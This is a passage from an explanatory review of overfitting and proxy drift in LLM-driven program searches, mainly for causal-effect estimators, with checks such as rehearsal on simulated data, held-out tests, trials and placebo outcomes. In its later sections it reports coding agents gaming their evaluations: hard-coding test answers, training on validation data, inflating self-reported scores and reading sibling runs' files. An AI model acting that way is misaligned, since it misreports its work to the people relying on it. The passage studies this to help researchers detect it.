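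Liu and colleagues compared this system with two variants, one that used a single proxy at a time and one whose proxies did not evolve. When the task was to design a device that separates light by wavelength, the full system improved on the starting program by 656%, the single-proxy variant by 341% and the fixed-proxy variant by 430%. When the task was to manage network queues, the improvements were 6.0%, 5.1% and 5.2%, and the single-proxy runs varied enough to account for the gap. Across five tasks, the full system needed on average 59% fewer real evaluations to nearly match a search without evolving proxies.

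Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, let LLM agents add and reweight scores between rounds of a search for new molecules and materials. When they kept the scores fixed in a search for antibiotics, predicted activity rose but the molecules became less suitable as drugs. The agents detected this pattern and added scores to correct it. The researchers also made 24 nanobodies, small antibody-like proteins, and three of them bound to the target. The combined score separated these three from the rest ($p=0.03$), but no single score did. With only three binders this is weak evidence, and the combined score had already helped choose the 24.

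A system can also stop relying on its main proxy. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) used LLM agents to improve the training of a language model for a reasoning competition. For two rounds the internal score and the competition's public score rose together, to 0.84. In the third round the internal score jumped to 0.93, but the public score reached only 0.85. The supervising agent then asked for changes that might lower the internal score and raise the public one, such as rebalancing the types of puzzle in the training data. The next round ended with an internal score of 0.89 and a public score of 0.86. This was a single campaign, and the 0.01 gain in the public score could be noise. The system's fixed rules also gave the public score priority from the start, so the agents did not have to work out which score to trust.

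A search for causal estimators on observational data has no public score, and the true individual effects cannot be measured on any budget. At best, a randomised experiment could provide an outside check on the average effect.

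## How can the gap be detected before a result is trusted?

On a benchmark, researchers can score finished programs with both the proxy and the true effects and see how closely the two scores agree. Wang and colleagues did this for InferenceEvolve. Some of the correlations are high, but they come from so few runs that they provide little evidence about the proxy.

### The reported correlations

The first three rows compare the proxy scores of final programs with their true scores. The last row compares one part of the ACIC 2022 proxy, the share of intervals that contain the proxy's target, with the share that contain the true effect.

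| Benchmark | Correlation | Sample | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP | 0.97 | 4 runs | 0.03 | 0.13 to 0.999 |
| LaLonde | 0.77 | 4 runs | 0.23 | −0.74 to 0.995 |
| ACIC 2016 | 0.50 | 3 runs | 0.67 | cannot be calculated |
| ACIC 2022 (interval coverage only) | 0.99 | 76 checkpoints | $1.3\times10^{-67}$ | depends on how many checkpoints are independent |

The intervals use Fisher's method, which converts a correlation $r$ from $n$ runs into a quantity that is roughly normal:

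$$z=\tfrac12\log\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}.$$

For IHDP, $z$ is 2.09 with a standard error of 1, so the 95% interval for $z$ runs from 0.13 to 4.05, which converts back to correlations between 0.13 and 0.999. For LaLonde, the same steps give an interval that includes strongly negative correlations. With three runs, the standard error is undefined because its formula divides by zero.

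Fisher's method is only approximate in such small samples, but the p-values lead to a similar conclusion. If two normally distributed scores are unrelated, a sample of four is equally likely to produce any correlation from −1 to 1. The chance of a correlation of at least 0.97 in either direction is 3%, and the chance of one of at least 0.77 is 23%. With three runs, unrelated scores produce a correlation of at least 0.50 in either direction two-thirds of the time.

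A high correlation can also come from a single bad program. Suppose four programs have these errors:

| Program | True error | Proxy loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| B | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| D | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The proxy's correlation with the true objective is 0.99, yet it ranks the three good programs in reverse order. This could matter on IHDP, where most proxy-guided runs did well and a few did badly. There, the proxy may separate the failed runs from the rest but rank the rest poorly.

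A larger sample was available because Wang and colleagues ran 12 proxy-guided searches on each benchmark. The searches used different values of $\lambda$ in their scores, but the evaluator could re-score all 12 final programs with the same value. A correlation of 0.97 across 12 programs would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.89 to 0.99.

The ACIC 2022 result looks much stronger, but its tiny p-value assumes that the 76 checkpoints are independent, and they may not be. The software saved a checkpoint every five iterations, or 20 per run, so the 76 could come from as few as four runs. Consecutive checkpoints often have the same best program. In the truth-guided run that the supplement describes, no new best program appeared between iterations 52 and 88. The correlation is also only for coverage. Wang and colleagues report none for the term with the largest fixed weight in that proxy, the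 distance between the program's estimate and the target.

Someone with real data can't calculate any of these correlations, because the true effects are missing. The checks below are in the order that person could run them, starting before the real search.

### Rehearse the search on simulated data

The most informative check is to run the whole search on simulated data that resemble the real data, sometimes with the truth and sometimes with the proxy:

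1. Fit a simulator to the real data. Keep the real covariates, and simulate who gets treated and both potential outcomes.
2. Run several truth-guided and several proxy-guided searches, using the seed program, prompts and number of iterations planned for the real search.
3. Measure the true error of every final program on simulated datasets that no search has used.
4. Repeat with simulators in which confounding is stronger or effects vary more between people.

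RealCause, the simulator that Mahajan and colleagues used, suits the first step. Its creators use plots and statistical tests to check that the simulated data resemble the real data. But real data never contain both outcomes for the same person, so no such test can confirm that the simulated individual effects are realistic, which is why the fourth step is included. Curth and van der Schaar found that the best proxy depended on how complex the effects were, so a proxy that passes with one simulator may fail with another.

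Unlike a correlation among a few programs, a rehearsal tests the proxy while a search is optimizing it. It would probably have caught the failure on ACIC 2016. Given the spread between runs there, three searches of each kind would have shown an average gap in √PEHE of about 2.6 standard errors. Occasional failures are harder to catch. If one run in six fails, as on IHDP, three rehearsals have a 58% chance of missing the problem, and even 12 have an 11% chance.

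Rehearsals take a moderate amount of compute. In an illustrative budget from Wang and colleagues, one InferenceEvolve run uses 1.2 million input tokens and 0.2 million output tokens, so six rehearsals would use about 7.2 million and 1.2 million, plus the compute needed to run the candidate programs.

Kramár and colleagues used a much cheaper method, a simulated search, when they designed probes for Gemini with AlphaEvolve. To decide whether they needed to spend more compute on reducing noise, they modeled each program's score as a random improvement over the seed plus random measurement noise. For example, suppose the true √PEHE of candidate programs has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the measurement noise has one of 0.2. The best-scoring of 100 programs will seem to beat the average candidate by 0.56, but its true advantage will be only 0.11. Four times as many replicates would halve the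 noise, making the apparent advantage 0.35 and the true advantage 0.18. Such a simulation can show that an evaluator is too noisy before any LLM calls are made, but it can't detect drift because it assumes the proxy is right on average.

Kramár and colleagues also recommend starting with a short real search. They compared its results on measures the search did not optimise, worked out why those measures lagged behind the score, and then ran a larger one.

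### Look for the point where true error starts to rise

A user who compares only final programs in a rehearsal may miss that the true error fell at first and then rose. The user can check for this by measuring the true error of the best program at each saved checkpoint. If the true error starts to rise while the proxy score keeps rising, the search has gone on too long, and the user can shorten the real search. If the true error rises from the start, the user can change the proxy instead.

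A similar problem occurs when researchers tune the settings of ordinary machine-learning models. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) cites a large reanalysis by Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), which found that overfitting during tuning is common and usually mild. In some cases, though, the tuned settings worked worse on new data than the defaults or the settings the researchers had started with. The proxy-guided programs on ACIC 2016 may likewise be worse than their seed.

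Wang and colleagues saved the programs needed for this check. They re-scored checkpoints to study interval coverage on ACIC 2022, but they don't report how true error changed during the proxy-guided runs on ACIC 2016. Those results would show whether the runs ever produced a program with lower true error than the seed.

Averaging the curves of several rehearsals gives a safer stopping point than taking the best checkpoint of one, because the lowest of 20 noisy errors is partly luck. The turning point on real data may still come earlier or later, and a program can deteriorate in ways the simulator does not reproduce.

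### Why held-out data wear out

After the search ends, the user needs to test the result on data that played no part in it. Setting data aside isn't enough if the search keeps using scores on that data, or if the person running the search keeps checking them.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how quickly repeated use can spoil a test set. Its simulation used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label of +1 or −1, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. The simulated analyst kept only attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in both. The analyst then picked the 500 of these with the strongest correlations in the training set and let each one vote for a label.

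This classifier was right more than 63% of the time on the held-out data because of how its attributes were chosen. A normal variable above the one-standard-deviation cut-off averages 1.525 standard deviations. With 10,000 examples, one standard deviation of a correlation is 0.01, so each chosen attribute has an average correlation of about 0.015 with the held-out labels. Over 500 attributes, this shifts the total vote by about 7.6 in the right direction, while the vote's random variation has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{500}\approx22.4$. The vote is therefore right with probability $\Phi(7.6/22.4)\approx63\%$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. On fresh data the shift disappears, and accuracy returns to 50%.

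The analyst had used the held-out data only to check attributes found in the training data. But the attributes that passed each agreed with the held-out data a little by chance, and this agreement added up when the classifier combined 500 of them. A program search can overfit in the same way when it keeps small improvements that are due to chance in one dataset.

Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, an algorithm that limits what each check reveals. The analyst never sees the held-out data directly. If a result on the training data is close to the held-out result, Thresholdout only confirms this. Otherwise, it returns a corrected value with random noise added, and it allows only a fixed number of these corrections. In the same experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes did carry some information, the analyst still found a good classifier.

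### What automated research loops have shown since

Evidence from 2026 suggests that a search that receives only scores on a large dataset may overfit very little. Bertran and colleagues gave Claude-based agents eight machine-learning tasks, including image classification and language modelling. The agents trained models, received a validation score for each, and tried again, in some cases several hundred times. Performance on data withheld from the agents kept pace with the validation score on all eight tasks. Telling the agents only whether each model had beaten the previous best worked at least as well.

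In a second experiment, the agents could read the validation data and were told to maximise validation performance "at all costs". Many trained on that data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Bertran and colleagues then asked a fresh agent to reproduce each model from a description of at most 128 tokens, without the validation data. The fresh agent fell clearly short at all 38 checkpoints and at six of the other 64. A description that short has no room for the peculiarities of a dataset, so a gain that the fresh agent can reproduce is probably a real gain in the score.

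This reproduction test would be a useful addition to a causal program search, but it would miss drift. An instruction to compute a doubly robust pseudo-outcome for each person and return it unsmoothed takes far fewer than 128 tokens. A fresh agent could follow it and reproduce both the excellent proxy score and the large true error.

The reassuring result also depends on the size of the test sets, which had at least 5,000 examples on these tasks. Bertran and colleagues prove that with 5,000 examples, one-bit feedback and at most 50 attempts, the reported accuracy is within about 2.4 percentage points of the truth at the first improvement and within 4.7 at the seventh. These limits hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. The first limit would be about 31 points with 30 independent test cases, the number of replicates that the truth-guided searches on ACIC 2022 used for feedback. The proof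 also requires each test case's score to have a fixed range, so it doesn't cover squared distances to pseudo-outcomes, which have no upper limit.

Other search loops have had more trouble with overfitting. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes an experiment by Toledo and colleagues on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions for AI agents. Choosing each agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of entries that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. This overstates the harm from overfitting, because choosing by test score also picks entries that were lucky on the test. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap partly to agents gaming scores they reported themselves, and partly to using the same validation data both to guide the search and to choose the final entry. Bertran and colleagues ruled out the first cause in their own work by computing scores outside the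 agents' control.

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) saw memorisation in a real product. They asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to write software that identifies the Quran verses in a speech transcript. Each agent did three runs against a visible evaluation set. Codex's error score was about a tenth of Claude Code's, but its programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, largely as answers to particular test items, while Claude Code's contained none.

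The researchers then added a held-out test set and told the agents about it, removed the expected answers from error reports, and isolated the runs from one another. The memorisation disappeared. On the held-out data, Codex's programs had the lower error in identifying and separating verses (0.085 compared with 0.121), but they were worse at rejecting speech that wasn't recitation. The researchers made all the changes at once, so nobody can tell which mattered most. But isolation was necessary, because agents had read other runs' work through shared version-control files and left notes for future runs.

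### Keep fresh data and a second proxy out of the search

The simplest protection is to use the final test once. *SoL-Pi* (2026), which automatically searches for ways to make AI agents use fewer tokens, fixed its measures and acceptable losses before the search began. It ran the held-out test only on frozen candidates and rejected any that failed, with no further optimisation. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) follows the same rule and explains that it matters because hypotheses, code and even data in this kind of system can all change in response to one validation score.

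The rule has to apply to the user as well as the software. If a worthless program has a 5% chance of passing the final test, and a user runs 20 searches and tests each winner on the same data, at least one will pass 64% of the time. A user who wants to choose among checkpoints needs three groups of people: one for the search, one for choosing the checkpoint and one for the final test. In a small study, this may leave too few people in each group.

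The final test of a causal estimator has to use new people and hide their outcomes. The program should learn from one group, then estimate effects for a second group from covariates alone. If outcomes are visible, a program that returns each person's own pseudo-outcome will score just as well on new people, because it applies the same bad method to them and doesn't rely on memorised data.

Fresh data also leave the proxy's systematic errors in place, so the user needs a second proxy that the search never optimised and that differs from the first as much as possible. If the search used doubly robust pseudo-outcomes and the R-loss, the second proxy could be a T score with carefully tuned outcome models, or a score based on matching. The user would compute it for the seed and the final program. If the final program does better than the seed on the first proxy but worse on the second, it has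 probably exploited an error in one of them. If it does better on both, it may still benefit from an error they share, which is also the weakness of combining proxies during the search. Once someone uses the second proxy to restart or redirect the search, it becomes part of the objective and is no longer an independent check.

### Compare the result with simple alternatives

A search can improve on its seed and still be a waste of effort if existing methods do better. Cozzuto (2026), in *Capability-Bounded Code Evolution with Large Language Models*, used an LLM to evolve programs that plan delivery routes for vehicles with limited capacity. On held-out problems, the evolved programs always produced valid routes and beat the weaker baselines, but they did not beat Clarke–Wright savings, a classical method. PyVRP, an existing solver, beat both. The search would have looked like a success if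 it had been compared with only the weaker baselines.

The methods an evolved program is compared with should get a comparable search budget. The program was selected from about 100 attempts, so a causal forest with default settings is a weak baseline. A fairer baseline would be the best of 100 tuned forests, or the best of 100 programs that the LLM wrote separately without feedback. Cozzuto used budget-matched comparisons to test whether showing the LLM records of earlier attempts helped. In the last comparison, no version of this feature reliably improved on a search without it.

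Comparing an evolved program only with its seed can overstate how much the search improved the accuracy of the estimates, because a different program written from a single prompt may be about as accurate as the evolved one. On ACIC 2022, Wang and colleagues tested one single-prompt program from each of several LLMs on 50 replicates. DeepSeek v3.1's program had an RMSE of 19.44, close to the proxy-guided average of 19.72, although the replicates differed. The seed, which GPT-5 wrote, was far less accurate, and two other programs had an RMSE of 89.24. DeepSeek's program would still have been useless for judging uncertainty, because its 90% intervals contained the true effect only 2% of the time.

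In a rehearsal, the user can make this comparison with the true effects. On the real data, the user has only the withheld proxy and the estimates. If several standard methods estimate the gain from job training at about 1,800 dollars and the evolved program estimates it at 3,000, the user should find out which step in the code causes the difference. Agreement between the program and the standard methods is weaker evidence, since standard methods can share the same bias.

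### Use a trial or a placebo outcome

A randomised trial provides evidence that doesn't depend on the proxy's assumptions, because it assigns treatment at random. The user would run the evolved program on observational data about a similar population and compare the average treatment effect it estimates with the trial's.

Trials are often too imprecise to detect a moderate error. In the National Supported Work experiment, an observational estimate $1,000 above the experimental estimate would still fall inside the experiment's confidence interval. To have an 80% chance of detecting a $500 error, the trial would need about 13 times as many participants, even if the observational estimate had no sampling error. People in a trial may also respond differently from people who enrol on their own.

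A trial can help rank programs that estimate individual effects, even though it can't measure any individual's effect. The researchers know the chance of treatment, so the doubly robust pseudo-outcome is right on average even if the outcome models are wrong. If the programs are given only the trial participants' covariates, a large enough trial will rank them correctly for people like those participants. The pseudo-outcomes are still noisy, so detecting small differences between programs would require a large sample.

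A placebo outcome is something the treatment can't have affected. Training that starts in 2026, for example, can't change earnings in 2025. A user could remove 2025 earnings from the covariates, run the program with them as the outcome, and adjust only for what was known before 2025. The estimated effect should be close to zero. An estimate of −$1,500 would mean that people who enrolled were already earning $1,500 less than people who didn't, even after adjusting for the remaining covariates.

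A placebo result far from zero could come from the dip in earnings that often precedes enrolment, which the real analysis may correct for because it includes 2025 earnings. A result near zero does not rule out bias either. The test would miss a confounder that appeared after 2025, such as a new job offer that made someone less likely to enrol, and if the interval around zero is wide, the bias could still be large. The test must use the frozen final version of the program, because a search with access to placebo results could favour programs that return zero for them.

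### Read the final code

Agents that inspect code for exploits can help, but a person who knows the problem should also read the program. For a causal estimator, the reader should check how each subject's estimate depends on that subject's own outcome, how the program handles extreme propensities, and whether it models the propensity at all. When three LLMs reviewed InferenceEvolve's 96 truth-guided programs, they found 15 that used a constant or a rough substitute for the propensity. That shortcut may work on the benchmark where the program evolved but fail on data where treatment depends strongly on covariates.

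LLM summaries of code also need checking. The three reviewers agreed on the general family of estimator for 84 of the 96 programs, but they agreed on the most similar published method for only 42. Two graduate students who knew causal inference reviewed the reviewers' results.

Program length is easy to measure but provides only weak evidence of a gap. The median proxy-guided program had 119.5 lines, compared with 104 for truth-guided programs and 54 for programs that LLMs wrote from a single prompt. Most of the growth from 54 lines occurred even when the search used the true effects. The two groups of evolved programs also aren't fully comparable, because half of the truth-guided runs, but none of the proxy-guided runs, had more replicates to search on. When LLMs described each program in a paragraph, the median description was only 6% longer for proxy-guided programs than for truth-guided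 ones.

The benchmarks also show no consistent link between code length and failure. The code grew most in the proxy-guided programs for ACIC 2016, which did badly, and in the truth-guided programs for ACIC 2022, the best of which did very well. In the search for Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues kept a simple design from early in the run and a more complicated one from the end. The later design had a lower overall test error (2.53% compared with 2.87%) and missed far fewer known jailbreaks.

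Reading the extra lines is more informative than counting them. In the Quran experiment, all three of Codex's first programs were longer than any of Claude Code's, but the researchers established memorisation by counting six-digit verse numbers in the code. A reader of an evolved estimator could look for similar signs, such as constants with no statistical explanation, rules that apply to very few people, or corrections that matter only for one dataset.

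### The error that observed data cannot reveal

Most of these checks assume that the data record every important confounder. The proxy and the candidate programs rely on the same assumption, so both can be wrong even when they agree perfectly.

Suppose that half of a group of people with identical covariates are highly motivated, which no survey has recorded. Motivated people earn 4,000 dollars more whether or not they train, and training raises everyone's earnings by 2,000. If 80% of motivated people enrol and 20% of the others do, motivated people make up 80% of those who trained and 20% of those who didn't. The difference in average earnings is then

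$$2{,}000+(0.8-0.2)\times4{,}000=4{,}400.$$

With perfect nuisance models and unlimited data, the doubly robust pseudo-outcomes also average 4,400. The proxy therefore scores a program that returns 4,400 higher than one that returns the correct 2,000, and more data would only make this wrong ranking more certain.

No proxy computed from the same data could fix this. Imagine a second group in which training is assigned at random. With training, 80% of people would earn 6,000 dollars above some base level and 20% would earn 2,000 above it. Without training, 20% would earn 4,000 above it and the rest would earn the base level. The average effect in this group really is 4,400 dollars. Yet the two groups produce the same observed data, with the same earnings in the same proportions among those who trained and those who didn't. Any score computed from those data will rank the possible answers the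 same way for both groups, so it will favour the wrong answer in at least one of them.

The standard benchmarks can't expose this problem, because their designers usually make treatment depend only on covariates that the estimator receives. An ordinary rehearsal has the same limitation. A user can add a confounder to the simulator and then delete it from the data, which shows how much harm a confounder of that strength would do but not whether the real data have one. A truth-guided search on such simulations might even produce an estimator that subtracts 2,400 dollars from every estimate, which would be right in the simulator and arbitrary anywhere else. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a gap between simulation and reality and do not present InferenceEvolve as a replacement for expert analysis of real data.

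A trial can reveal the error, and a placebo outcome sometimes can, because both add information that the proxy lacks. Without either, the user can still calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result. If training had no effect and some unrecorded trait were 30 percentage points more common among people who trained, that trait would have to raise earnings by 6,000 dollars to produce an apparent gain of 1,800 dollars. Whether such a trait is plausible depends on how people came to enrol.
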